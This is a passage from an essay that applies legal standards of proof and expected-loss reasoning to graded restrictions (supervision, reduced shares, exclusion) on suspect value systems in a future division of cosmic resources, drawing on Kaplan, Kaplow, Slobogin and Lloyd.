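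This back-and-forth between values and results is a version of what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. It can catch mistakes like the misplaced comparison, but it also lets people adjust the values until they get the threshold they already wanted. Jellema defends the method on the grounds that critics can at least see and dispute its assumptions.

Surveys do not settle the values either. In one that Jellema describes, researchers asked psychiatrists and former psychiatric patients about physical restraints in hospitals. The median patient thought one unnecessary use was as bad as 141 failures to use restraints when they were needed, while the median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. In Kaplan's formula, these answers give a threshold of 0.99 for the patient and 0.125 for the psychiatrist. Members of a suspect value system and the neighbours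 who fear it would probably disagree similarly.

Kaplan concluded that the required probability should vary with the crime and even with the defendant. Tribe replied that lawmakers should set one probability for a whole class of cases, partly because a juror who hopes the accused is guilty may let that hope affect the standard. Much of the variation comes from the restriction itself, and setting a threshold for each restriction captures that part. Jellema, for example, calculates a threshold of 9% for a few days' detention that could prevent a murder and 91% for two years' detention that could prevent a minor assault.

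### Several restrictions

Page says that regulators may ignore a chemical, regulate it or ban it, but calculates a threshold for only two options. Someone choosing among four options for a value system needs two numbers for each. Let *w* be the wrong that the option does if the system is benign, and *h* the harm that remains if the system is abhorrent. (This *w* has nothing to do with the weight of bads in the earlier calculation about threats.) The values here are purely illustrative:

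| Option | Loss if benign (*w*) | Loss if abhorrent (*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| Full share | 0 | 100 |
| Supervision | 10 | 30 |
| Reduced share | 40 | 10 |
| Exclusion | 120 | 0 |

Supervision does little wrong to a benign system and prevents most of the harm from an abhorrent one. Exclusion prevents all the harm but wrongs a benign system three times as much as a reduced share does, perhaps because it ends the system's projects. How the loss actually grows as a share shrinks is a separate question.

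The expected loss from an option is (1 − *p*)*w* + *ph*. Moving to the next harsher option adds some wrong, Δ*w*, if the system is benign, and averts some harm, Δ*h*, if it is abhorrent. The move is worthwhile when *p*Δ*h* is greater than (1 − *p*)Δ*w*, which means when

*p* > Δ*w* / (Δ*w* + Δ*h*).

This is the two-option formula again, applied to each pair of neighbours:

| Step | Added wrong (Δ*w*) | Harm averted (Δ*h*) | Threshold |
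|---|---|---|---|
| Full share to supervision | 10 | 70 | 0.125 |
| Supervision to reduced share | 30 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Reduced share to exclusion | 80 | 10 | 0.89 |

A tribunal would leave a system alone below 0.125, supervise it up to 0.60, reduce its share up to 0.89 and exclude it above that. The expected losses at five probabilities bear this out:

| Probability that the system is abhorrent | Full share | Supervision | Reduced share | Exclusion |
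|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 11 | 38.5 | 114 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 16 | 31 | 84 |
| 0.55 | 55 | 21 | 23.5 | 54 |
| 0.70 | 70 | 24 | 19 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 29 | 11.5 | 6 |

If full share and exclusion were the only options, the added wrong would be 120 and the harm averted 100, so the threshold for exclusion would be 120/220, or about 0.55. The row for 0.55 shows why the lighter options raise this threshold so much. Exclusion has an expected loss of 54, slightly below the 55 for a full share, but the expected loss for supervision is only 21. Once supervision and a reduced share have prevented 90 of the 100 units of harm, exclusion can prevent only the last 10, and it does another 80 units of wrong to a benign system, so the tribunal has to be much surer before choosing it.

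The thresholds depend on the size of the harm relative to the wrong. If every loss in the *h* column were ten times larger, they would fall to 0.01, 0.13 and 0.44. People who put a very high weight on suffering might accept such a table, and would then exclude some value systems that were more likely than not to be benign. Whether losses alone should be able to justify that is a separate question.

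Economists have studied a similar problem in criminal sentencing. Teichman (2018), in *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt*, argues that criminal law already uses several doctrines to match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. In *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, Siegel and Strulovici (2019) start with the best possible two-verdict system and add a lighter sentence for people convicted on weaker evidence. They prove that this can always raise social welfare, as their model defines it, without convicting anyone new or lengthening anyone's sentence. With two verdicts, the single sentence is a compromise between defendants who are almost certainly guilty and others who barely meet the standard. It is too harsh for the second group, which contains more innocent people, so a slightly shorter sentence for them is an improvement. In one numerical example, the original system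 imposes its full sentence when the probability of guilt is above 1/3, and the new system raises that threshold to 1/2.

Siegel and Strulovici keep the threshold for conviction unchanged to answer the objection that graded sentences give the state more power to punish. The four-option table does not have this safeguard. Adding lighter options raises the threshold for exclusion from 0.55 to 0.89, but lowers the threshold for any restriction at all from 0.55 to 0.125. A system with a probability of 0.30 would keep a full share if exclusion were the only alternative, but now comes under supervision. A cautious community could keep 0.55 as the minimum for every restriction, supervise systems between 0.55 and 0.60, and use the other two thresholds as before. No system would then do worse than under the two-option rule. However, the community would leave a system at 0.30 unrestricted, with an expected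 loss of 30 instead of 16 under supervision.

A tribunal may also be unsure about *p* itself. If it has to decide immediately, only its average estimate of *p* matters. Page describes a court that hears the manufacturer of a drug put the probability of harm at 0.2 and the other side put it at 0.8. The court finds the manufacturer slightly more credible and so arrives at a weighted average of 0.45. If the threshold is 0.3, the court should still rule against the drug.

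The spread matters if the tribunal can wait and investigate. Suppose a system's probability is 0.60 and an inquiry is equally likely to move it to 0.40 or 0.80. Without the inquiry, the lowest expected loss is 22. With it, the tribunal would either supervise the system at 0.40, for an expected loss of 18, or reduce its share at 0.80, for an expected loss of 16. These average 17, so the inquiry is worth up to 5 units. An inquiry that could only move a system from 0.30 to 0.25 or 0.35 would be worth nothing, because the tribunal would supervise the system either way. As Siegel and Strulovici find for trials, evidence is most useful near a threshold, and an extra verdict adds another threshold where evidence can be useful.

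### When an option disappears

Any of the restrictions might turn out to be impossible in practice. Inspectors may be unable to reach a distant galaxy, or a resource may be impossible to divide. The remaining thresholds then change, even though the evidence and the losses stay the same:

| Restrictions available | Supervision | Reduced share | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
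| Supervision and exclusion | 0.125 | – | 0.79 |
| Reduced share and exclusion | – | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Exclusion only | – | – | 0.55 |

Each threshold depends on the next lighter option still available. Without a reduced share, a tribunal must compare exclusion with supervision. The added wrong is 110 and the harm averted is 30, so the threshold falls to 110/140, or 0.79. Losing supervision lowers the threshold for a reduced share from 0.60 to 0.31 but does not change the threshold for exclusion. Exclusion becomes much easier to justify only when both lighter options are gone. The English care cases are closest to the bottom row, since no lighter measure is available if the case fails.

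A value system can lose resources because the options change, even if nobody has learned anything new about it. A system with a 0.40 probability of being abhorrent would ordinarily be supervised. If inspections become impossible, a reduced share has the lowest expected loss in the loss table, because the alternative is to leave the system unsupervised. But this gives rivals who want a group's galaxies a reason to claim that supervision cannot work, or to sabotage it. A tribunal should therefore ask for evidence that a lighter option is unavailable. It should also accept some loss to keep that option open. For the system at 0.40, losing supervision raises the lowest expected loss from 18 to 28, so keeping the inspectors is worth up to 10 units in that case alone.

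### Keeping the thresholds in order

The thresholds in the example rise with the severity of the restriction, but the formula does not guarantee this for every table. If *r* is the ratio Δ*w*/Δ*h* at some step, the threshold for that step is *r*/(1 + *r*), which rises with *r*. The thresholds therefore rise only if Δ*w*/Δ*h* rises at each step, meaning that each further restriction adds more wrong per unit of extra harm it averts than the one before. In the example the ratios are 0.14, 1.5 and 8.

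This is plausible if the lighter restrictions stop the harms that are easiest to stop, but a restriction that works badly can break the pattern. Suppose the sect fools its inspectors so often that supervision leaves 90 of the 100 units of harm, while still doing 10 units of wrong to a benign system. The step from a full share to supervision then adds 10 units of wrong and averts 10 units of harm, so its threshold is 0.50. The step from supervision to a reduced share adds 30 units of wrong and averts 80 units of harm, so its threshold is 30/110, or 0.27. At a probability of 0.40, a tribunal that used both thresholds would have enough evidence to reduce the sect's share but not enough to supervise it.

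Swapping the two thresholds would not help, because supervision is never the best choice here. A full share has a lower expected loss than supervision below 0.50, and a reduced share does above 0.27, so at least one of them is always better. The tribunal should drop supervision and compare a full share with a reduced one, which gives a threshold of 0.31.

Supervision is worth including as an option only if it can do better than a lottery between a reduced share and a full share. Suppose the tribunal gave the sect a reduced share with probability 1/4 and a full share with probability 3/4. The expected loss would be 10 if the sect were benign and 77.5 if it were abhorrent. If supervision also causes a loss of 10 when the sect is benign, it must keep the loss below 77.5 when the sect is abhorrent. The tribunal doesn't have to run the lottery, but a restriction that does worse than one is never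 the best option, however likely the sect is to be abhorrent.

If a tribunal uses one probability and one loss table and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss, its thresholds will be in the right order. The advantage of any harsher option over any milder one is *p*Δ*h* − (1 − *p*)Δ*w*, which rises steadily with *p*. Once the harsher option is better, it stays better as *p* rises, so stronger evidence never leads to a lighter restriction. Options that are never best have no threshold. Siegel and Strulovici prove the corresponding result for prison sentences of any length: the best sentence never gets shorter as the probability of guilt rises.

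The argument assumes that the losses do not change with *p*. Tribe doubted this, since a juror might think it worse to convict an innocent person on weak evidence than on evidence that seemed overwhelming. He showed that if the values of the outcomes vary with *p*, even in a straight line, the better verdict may change at two points, so there is no single threshold. In the straight-line case, however, this can happen only if someone would rather acquit a person who is certainly guilty or convict one who is certainly innocent. Similarly, if the harsher of two options is better when a value system is certainly abhorrent and worse when it is certainly benign, a straight-line relationship gives exactly one threshold between them, though more complicated relationships could still give more than one.

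Thresholds set separately for each tier have no such guarantee. Suppose one committee decides when to supervise and worries mostly about privacy, while another decides when to reduce shares and worries mostly about victims. Given its concerns, the first might sensibly choose 0.50, and the second 0.30. Together, these thresholds produce the same absurd result as the incompetent inspectors.

A subtler error is to compare every restriction only with a full share. This gives thresholds of 0.125 for supervision, 0.31 for a reduced share and 0.55 for exclusion. The last two are far too low because the comparisons leave out the lighter restrictions. Checking the order of the thresholds would not reveal the error, since they still rise in the right order. At a probability of 0.60, the tribunal would exclude a system at an expected loss of 48, when either lighter restriction would have an expected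 loss of 22.

People who choose thresholds by intuition can check them by working out what losses they imply. Any rising set of thresholds fits some loss table. The earlier thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 imply that each unit of averted harm comes with 1 unit of added wrong at the first step, 3 at the second and 9 at the third. In the loss table above, supervision does only 10 units of wrong to avert 70 of harm. Someone who accepts those losses but requires a probability of 0.5 before imposing supervision is asking for far more proof than the losses justify.

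## Where do supervision and reduced shares belong on the scale?

The loss table for the four options was based on the assumption that a reduced share would work well. How well it would work depends on how much a group can do with part of its resources, and in some cases a reduced share is never the best choice.

### When to withhold part of a share

Suppose that wrong and harm both rise in proportion to resources. Withholding a quarter of a benign system's share does a quarter of the wrong that exclusion does, and an abhorrent system with three-quarters of its share does three-quarters of the harm. If a full share and exclusion each cost 100 when they are mistaken, and a tribunal withholds a fraction *x* of the share, the expected loss is

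100(1 − *p*)*x* + 100*p*(1 − *x*) = 100*p* + 100(1 − 2*p*)*x*,

where *p* is again the probability that the system is abhorrent. This is a straight line in *x*, so its lowest point is always at one end. The tribunal should withhold nothing when *p* is below 0.5 and everything when it is above. Different costs would move the 0.5, but withholding half would still be no better than tossing a coin between a full share and exclusion.

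Carlsmith's paperclip sect may be a case of this kind. Halving its galaxies would halve the number of paperclips it makes and, if the rumour about its factories is true, the number of minds that suffer. Supervision is a better compromise because inspectors can stop the suffering without reducing the number of paperclips.

Often, though, a group that loses a tenth of its share can give up the projects it cares about least. The wrong then rises slowly at first and faster later. Suppose it grows as the square of the fraction withheld, so that withholding 10% does 1 unit of wrong, withholding half does 25 and withholding everything does 100. The harm from an abhorrent system is still proportional to what it keeps. The expected loss is now 100(1 − *p*)*x*² + 100*p*(1 − *x*), which is lowest when

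*x* = *p* / (2(1 − *p*)).

The best fraction to withhold is therefore half the odds that the system is abhorrent, up to a limit of 1:

| Probability that the system is abhorrent | Best fraction to withhold |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6% |
| 0.33 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 75% |
| 0.67 or more | 100% |

This scale has no steps and no minimum standard of proof, so a group would lose 1% of its share on a 2% suspicion. In practice, even a tiny cut probably does some wrong, because the group has to defend itself and its neighbours learn that it is under suspicion. If any cut adds one unit of wrong for these reasons, the tribunal should withhold nothing until *p* reaches 1/6, then start with a cut of 10%.

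Courts prefer a few fixed steps, and a tribunal with a single intermediate step would get most of the benefit of a continuous scale. If we leave aside the extra unit and the tribunal can withhold only nothing, half or everything, the threshold formula gives 0.33 for withholding half and 0.60 for exclusion. The expected loss is then never more than about 4 units above the lowest possible. Without the option of withholding half, the gap would reach 12.5 units at *p* = 0.5. Fixed steps also give the two sides less to dispute, since on a continuous scale every small change in *p* would shift resources.

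### Easily satisfied groups

Some groups could lose far more than half their share and be almost as well off by their own standards. Forethought distinguishes easily satisfied views, whose holders can get nearly everything they want from a small amount of resources, from views that are linear in resources, for which twice as many galaxies are twice as good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that giving many of the easily satisfied views a near-best future could take a tiny fraction of cosmic resources, and they recommend doing so.

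Consider a group that gets 90% of its value from the first 1% of its share, perhaps because its members mainly want a few pleasant planets. If the group is abhorrent, its harm is proportional to its resources. Cutting its share to 1% adds 10 units of wrong and averts 99 units of harm, so the threshold is 10/109, or 0.09. Taking the last 1% adds 90 units of wrong and averts 1 unit of harm, which raises the threshold to 90/91, or 0.99. Fairly weak evidence is therefore enough to take almost all of the group's resources, but taking the rest requires near certainty.

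By contrast, a sadist who wants to torture a few particular victims needs hardly any resources. Suppose a group would do 90% of its harm with the first 1% of its resources if it is abhorrent, but its value would be proportional to its resources if it is benign. Cutting it to 1% now has a threshold of 0.91, and taking the last 1% has a threshold of 0.01. Because the first cut has the higher threshold, a reduced share is never the best choice. At *p* = 0.5, leaving the group with 1% has an expected loss of 94.5, compared with 50 for either a full share or exclusion.

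| Value from the first 1%, if benign | Harm from the first 1%, if abhorrent | Threshold for cutting to 1% | Threshold for taking the last 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As the last two rows show, reducing a group's share helps only if its good aims need fewer resources than its bad ones would, even if the group is easily satisfied. Cutting shares may therefore be a poor way to deal with threats. Alice, who threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her, may need only enough resources to frighten him.

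A tribunal would also find it hard to tell which row a group belongs in. Self-interested wants usually bring rapidly diminishing returns, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that they need not. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. It also depends on what the group already owns. Very rich people have already met their easily satisfied wants, so extra resources go to their remaining wants, which may be linear. If a group has its pleasant planets before the division begins, 1% of its share of distant galaxies may be worth only about 1% as much to it as the full share.

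Easily satisfied groups would have a reason to mislead the tribunal by pretending to want more resources than they do. With the thresholds in the table, such a group loses 99% of its share at a probability of 0.09, while a group with linear values and proportional harm keeps its whole share until the probability reaches 0.5. A tribunal could weaken this incentive by refusing to reduce any share on evidence below a common minimum, but this would leave more resources with groups that barely want them.

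### Which restriction is harsher?

The graded scheme ranks supervision below a reduced share. That order fits the paperclip sect, which wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't mind inspectors. A secluded religious community that wants one planet and no outsiders might rank them the other way, because inspectors would spoil much of what it values, while losing some distant galaxies would hardly matter to it.

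Suppose that supervision would do 40 units of wrong to this community and a reduced share only 10, the reverse of the figures in the original loss table. If the community is abhorrent, the remaining harm is still 30 units under supervision and 10 with a reduced share. Supervision is now worse whether or not the community is abhorrent, so the tribunal should never use it. If the tribunal applied the ordinary thresholds, it would supervise the community at a 0.40 probability that it is abhorrent, with an expected loss of 36 units, compared with 10 for a reduced share.

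The harshness of supervision also depends on what it forbids. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. A ban on causing suffering barely restricts a group whose aims are compatible with it. But Forethought describes two people who both value worship and disagree about which god to worship. A rule that enforced one person's choice would leave the other with a full share but almost no way to use it for what they value.

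A reduced share is just as vague until someone specifies which resources to withhold. Most everyday aims concern people and places on Earth over the next few generations. Someone who wants the greatest possible total of wellbeing cares mostly about distant galaxies, because nearly all the matter is there. A group might get 99% of its value from the Solar System and, if it is abhorrent, do harm in proportion to the matter it controls. Withholding everything outside the Solar System does 1 unit of wrong and averts almost 100 units of harm, so the threshold is about 0.01. Withholding the Solar System instead does 99 units of wrong and averts almost no harm, so the threshold is close to 1. Some nearby things also can't be divided or replaced. Jews and Muslims both revere the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and distant resources would not compensate a believer who lost it.

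### Ranking restrictions by survey

If groups disagree about which restrictions are harsh, a tribunal could ask many people and use the average answer. Christopher Slobogin, an American law professor, has proposed something similar for police searches. His proportionality principle, which he traces to *Terry v. Ohio*, requires the police to have stronger justification for more intrusive searches. He would use public opinion to measure how intrusive each technique is, according to *Do We Need a New Fourth Amendment?*, a review of his book *Privacy at Risk*.

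Without surveys, judges have to guess what people find intrusive. One federal appeals court held that some searches of phones and laptops at the border are a "substantial intrusion" and require extra suspicion. According to *The Perceived Intrusiveness of Searching Electronic Devices at the Border*, other courts doubted that travellers mind these searches more than searches of their other belongings. Judges may also rank intrusions without admitting it. *The Fourth Amendment’s Hidden Intrusion Doctrine* argues that the U.S. Supreme Court considers how intrusive a search or arrest is when it decides whether the police had probable cause, although probable cause is supposed to be a single standard.

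Slobogin and Hazel (2021), in *A World of Difference?*, surveyed 1,597 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The respondents read 21 one-sentence descriptions of police actions and rated each from 0 ("not intrusive at all") to 100 ("extremely intrusive"). The instructions said that the target was presumed innocent and had not consented. These are some of the average ratings from the basic version:

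| Police action | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Getting someone's genetic data from their doctor | 76.0 |
| Searching a bedroom | 74.0 |
| Reading emails | 71.9 |
| Getting financial records | 70.8 |
| Tracking a phone's location | 60.3 |
| Patting someone down | 55.7 |
| Taking DNA from people under arrest | 49.1 |
| Stopping cars at a roadblock | 39.4 |
| Looking for a suspect in a police DNA database | 32.8 |

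The broad order looks reliable. Slobogin and Hazel also ran versions in which the police were investigating a serious crime, trying to prevent one, or had found the evidence they wanted. Across these and the basic version, only five of the 21 actions moved more than two places in the ranking, and none moved more than six. The ranking partly matches the law, which requires more justification for searching a bedroom than for a pat-down, but it differs on financial records. American courts generally hold that people give up their constitutional privacy in information they hand to a bank, but respondents thought getting these records was almost as intrusive as reading emails.

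The finer distinctions are less certain. Each average has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order of the top few is unclear. Individuals also disagreed widely. The ratings for a pat-down had a standard deviation of 27 points, larger than the 18-point gap between the averages for a pat-down and a bedroom search. An average ranking is therefore a poor guide to what any particular person minds, and the example of the religious community shows how much harm relying on one could do to a value system.

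The broad name of an intrusion was also a poor predictor of its rating. Police use of DNA appears at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, and Slobogin and Hazel conclude that the ratings depended mainly on where the police got the DNA. A survey about "supervision" would have the same problem, since one respondent might imagine an annual visit and another a camera in every room.

Another version asked respondents to imagine being the target. Ratings rose for 14 of the 21 actions and fell only for roadblocks. People seem to take intrusions less seriously when they happen to somebody else. A majority ranking the restrictions on an unpopular value system would probably underestimate the severity of most of them, so a fair survey would need to include people who might face those restrictions.

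The sample was younger, better educated and more often white than the American population, and Mechanical Turk users tend to care more about privacy. Slobogin and Hazel argue that this matters less for a ranking than for absolute levels, but setting a threshold requires more than a ranking. The ratings don't show that searching a bedroom does about twice as much wrong as stopping a car, and they don't measure how much harm either one prevents. The serious-crime version illustrates the problem, because its ratings were no lower than the basic ones, probably because each respondent saw only one version and used the whole scale for it.

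### Letting the group choose

A group usually knows better than a tribunal which restriction it would mind more. If supervision and a reduced share would protect everyone else equally well, the tribunal could let the group choose between them. Suppose either restriction would leave 20 units of harm if the group is abhorrent. The paperclip sect would choose supervision, and the religious community would choose a reduced share. If the group is benign, the restriction it chooses does it 10 units of wrong, while the other would do 40. The two restrictions then belong in the same tier, with a threshold of 10/90, or 0.11.

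If groups can choose their restriction, an abhorrent group may choose whichever one it can evade. Suppose half of all abhorrent groups are good at fooling inspectors. Under supervision, these groups do 35 units of harm and the others do 5, for an average of 20. A reduced share also leaves 20 units of harm from every abhorrent group. Given the choice, the skilled deceivers take supervision and the others take a reduced share, which raises the average to 27.5. For groups with a 0.40 probability of being abhorrent, this adds 3 units of expected harm. The choice could still be worth offering, because it prevents 9 units of expected wrong if half of the benign groups would otherwise get the restriction they mind more.

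The options therefore have to protect equally well against a group that chooses with bad intentions. Supervision would have to hold even the skilled deceivers to 20 units. The tribunal should also be slow to treat the choice as an admission of guilt, because the religious community has an innocent reason to refuse inspectors, even though a torturer would refuse them too.

### Shares in proportion to credence

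Each share could instead depend directly on probability, without tiers. Lloyd describes a rule of this kind, for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. In his example, an investment banker plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% confidence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. Lloyd treats each theory as an imaginary person who owns a part of her money equal to her confidence in it. These owners can trade if they both benefit, but here they have nothing to trade, so 60% goes to health and 40% to the climate.

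The best-known alternative is to maximise expected value across the theories. Suppose each theory considers a dollar five times as valuable at its favourite charity as at the other one. Each extra percentage point of the money that goes to health then raises the expected value slightly, so the banker should give health everything. Again, the result is all or nothing because value rises in proportion to money. Many people find an even-handed split more sensible. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, say that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

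A community could apply the idea to value systems in two ways. It could give each system a share equal to the community's credence that the system is right about what is valuable. The paperclip sect would then lose nearly all of its share, even if it were certainly harmless, because almost nobody believes that paperclips are the purpose of existence. Alternatively, the community could withhold a fraction of each system's share equal to the probability that the system is abhorrent. A system with a 0.9 probability of being abhorrent would keep 10% of its share, and only certainty would lead to exclusion.

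This second rule minimises expected loss if the wrong done to a group grows as the square of the fraction of its share withheld, and the harm the group does grows as the square of the fraction it keeps. A group with 10% of its share would then do only 1% of the harm it would do with its full share. That might be true of a group that must be very large to be dangerous, but it would be badly wrong about the sadist who does most of the harm with the first 1%.

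Lloyd discusses a related objection, that proportional division ignores how much is at stake. Two versions of a moral theory could rank everything in the same order, but with every difference mattering a hundred times as much under one version as under the other. Moving credence from the milder version to the stronger one would not change how Lloyd's rule divides the money. This seems like a serious omission if, under the theory, some practice is torture.

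Lloyd replies that different moral theories have no common unit for comparing what is at stake. For example, total utilitarianism judges a population by the sum of its happiness, while average utilitarianism judges it by the average. Suppose the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the change matters 12 billion times as much to the total view as to the average view, which is hard to believe. A different exchange rate would fix this case but give an equally strange result in another.

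If Lloyd is right, the reply is also a problem for the graded scheme. A loss table that measured the wrong by the restricted group's values and the harm by its neighbours' values would need the exchange rate that he thinks does not exist. A tribunal could avoid this by judging both by a single moral view, but it would have to choose whose view to use.

Kaczmarek and colleagues agree that simple proportional division can be reckless, and they use bargaining to correct it. In one of their examples, a donor is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which favors creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two gifts cancel out. Bed nets that protect children from malaria do some good under both theories, so the theories' imaginary representatives agree to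 spend everything on those. Bargaining still doesn't compare the size of values across theories, so multiplying all of one theory's values by ten does not change the deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a religion the donor barely believes in cannot take all her money by claiming that souls are at stake. Applied to value systems, bargaining would remove the reward for exaggeration, but it would also ignore suffering that really was ten times worse.

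Things that can't be divided, like a holy site, need a different rule. Lloyd would give each theory a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to a person's credence in it. Someone with 10% credence that it is right to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would then have a 10% chance of pushing him. Of the later paper's three co-authors, one finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They suggest an alternative, which is to take the option most likely to win.

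Proportional division also has much less appeal when the uncertainty is about facts. Lloyd points out what he regards as a bias in how people invest: those offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money in bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths in stocks. If the question is whether the paperclip sect really runs suffering minds, splitting the difference looks like the same mistake, and the community should compare expected losses instead. Lloyd's approach suits disputes in which everyone agrees on the facts but disagrees about whether they are bad. A possible example from Forethought is digital servants designed to enjoy their servitude and never complain. A community with 30% credence that this is gravely wrong could let that view control 30% of the resources, and the view's representative could trade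 some of them for an end to the practice.

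## Do harsher restrictions always need stronger proof?

Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that higher stakes don't change the standard of proof if they rise equally on both sides, though people often cite high stakes to defend strict standards. In the original loss table, the threshold for exclusion is 80/90, or 0.89. With ten times as many galaxies to divide, the added wrong and the harm averted might both be ten times larger, in which case the threshold would be 800/900, which is still 0.89.

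Judges often treat the importance of a case as reason enough to require stronger proof. Kaplow quotes Lord Denning, an English judge, who wrote in 1950 that worse crimes call for clearer proof. Kaplow criticizes *In re Winship* on similar grounds. The Court stressed what an innocent defendant could lose and how false convictions would damage public confidence, but it did not ask why society should have less at stake in false acquittals, which can also damage public confidence. Kaplow's reasoning implies that if a crime does more harm and nothing else changes, the proof required should be weaker.

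Whether a harsher restriction needs stronger proof therefore depends on how the ratio of added wrong to averted harm changes from one restriction to the next, not on severity alone.

### How a standard changes behaviour

The loss table takes each group's conduct as given, but Kaplow argues that a court's standard of proof also affects what people do before any case begins. A weaker standard increases the risk of punishment for both offenders and innocent people. It therefore deters more people from harmful acts, but it also discourages more people from innocent ones, an effect Kaplow calls chilling.

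His numbers fit the case of firms tempted to dump waste in a river. Suppose a weaker standard raises the expected penalty for dumping, which is the penalty times the chance of receiving it, from 100 to 110. Firms that save between 100 and 110 by dumping will now stop. If each would have done 300 units of damage, society gains about 195 per firm. The same change might raise the expected penalty for harmless activities that look like dumping from 10 to 12. Anyone who gains between 10 and 12 from such an activity will give it up, and society loses about 11 each time. The weaker standard is worthwhile unless it discourages 18 or more harmless activities for every act of dumping it prevents.

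Value systems would respond in similar ways if they knew the rules in advance. A group tempted to run its factories on suffering minds might decide against it. The paperclip sect might also abandon harmless research on digital minds for fear that inspectors would mistake it for torture.

These responses can defeat the purpose of a strict standard. Kaplow (2012) uses a formal model in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* to show that requiring stronger evidence can lead courts to punish more innocent people. Suppose 1,000 people run harmless factories and a tribunal wrongly punishes 2% of them, or 20 people. A stricter standard cuts the rate to 1.5% but encourages another 600 people to open harmless factories, so the tribunal now punishes 24 innocent people out of 1,600. Counting mistakes is a poor way to judge the stricter standard, because the 600 newcomers thought the risk worth taking and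 the change may still be an improvement.

Another of Kaplow's results gives grading some unexpected support, because it shows that harsher penalties and stronger proof work well together. Suppose a penalty of 100 falls on 60% of the guilty people who come to trial and 20% of the innocent ones. A legislature then raises the penalty to 120 and requires stronger proof, so that it falls on 50% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent. The guilty still expect to lose 60, so deterrence is unchanged, but the innocent expect to lose 12 instead of 20. However, this is a reason to replace a mild penalty with a severe one, whereas a graded scheme keeps both. Kaplow doesn't conclude that penalties should be as harsh as possible, because other considerations may favour milder ones.

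Deterrence matters less when a decision controls future conduct directly, as exclusion would. In Kaplow's example of a driving test, an examiner should be surer that someone is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous materials than before giving them an ordinary licence. Weaker evidence of danger should therefore be enough to refuse the hazardous-materials licence.

### The reverse scale

By the same reasoning, the worst accusations may need the least proof, because mistakenly dismissing them does the most harm. The idea is at least two centuries old. Kaplow quotes the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who thought a court should convict when citizens have less to fear from wrongful convictions than from the crimes that would follow if a guilty person went free.

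Erik Lillquist's main example is terrorism. He opens his paper by saying that, when suicide bombers may have bioweapons, preferring to free ten guilty people rather than convict one innocent person is "not just a luxury but a danger". Ross (2023), in *Criminal Proof*, explains why terrorism is a hard case for a fixed standard. Every legal system has a maximum punishment, so someone who kills a few people may get the same sentence as someone who blows up Times Square. Once a crime carries the maximum, greater harm no longer makes a mistaken conviction worse for the person convicted, so the threshold of proof falls.

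Exclusion is the maximum penalty for a value system, since it leaves nothing more to take. These thresholds come from the original loss table, with only the harm from an abhorrent system changed:

| Harm if the system is abhorrent | Supervision | Reduced share | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| As in the original table | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Ten times as much | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
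| A hundred times as much | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The thresholds rise from left to right in each row, so harsher restrictions on the same system need stronger proof. They fall from top to bottom because the same restriction needs weaker proof when the suspected harm is greater. A harsher restriction on a more dangerous system can therefore need weaker proof than a milder restriction on a less dangerous one. A tribunal would exclude the most dangerous kind of system at a probability of 0.07, but would supervise the least dangerous kind only at 0.59 or above.

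Larry Laudan's argument about violent reoffenders has a similar structure. He wanted to lower the criminal standard of proof in general, but Ross points out that his premises support lowering it only for crimes that people tend to repeat. In England and Wales, about 30% of people convicted of knife crimes had committed similar offences before, whereas only 4% of rape convictions between 2013 and 2017 involved someone with previous convictions. Other writers would lower the standard for sexual offences because fewer than 2% of complaints in England and Wales recently led to a conviction, and they think more convictions would deter offenders and express society's disapproval.

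Ross finds the reverse scale unacceptable because it could let courts convict people of murder on weaker evidence than they need for petty theft, and perhaps on evidence that leaves the defendant more likely innocent than guilty. Many readers will share his reaction, but it needs an explanation, because outside the courts people often act on small probabilities of serious wrongdoing.

### Rejecting an applicant at 6%

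Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996), in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, argue that people apply the criminal standard of proof to decisions where it does not belong. They begin with a Vermont police officer tried for sexually harassing a colleague. The judge excluded similar testimony from four other witnesses, and the jury acquitted the officer. His department then reinstated him, as if an employer had to answer the same question as a jury, on the same evidence and to the same standard.

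Schauer and Zeckhauser read a preponderance of the evidence as a probability of 0.51, clear and convincing evidence as roughly 0.75, and proof beyond reasonable doubt as roughly 0.95. A defendant therefore escapes conviction if there is a 0.06 chance he is innocent. They contrast this with a school that has several applicants for a teaching job and learns there is a 0.06 chance that one of them sexually harasses students. The school can reject him privately without giving a reason. A standard of 0.95 implies that convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If hiring a harasser is likewise 19 times as bad as passing over a harmless applicant, the threshold for rejection is 0.05, and the school should choose someone else.

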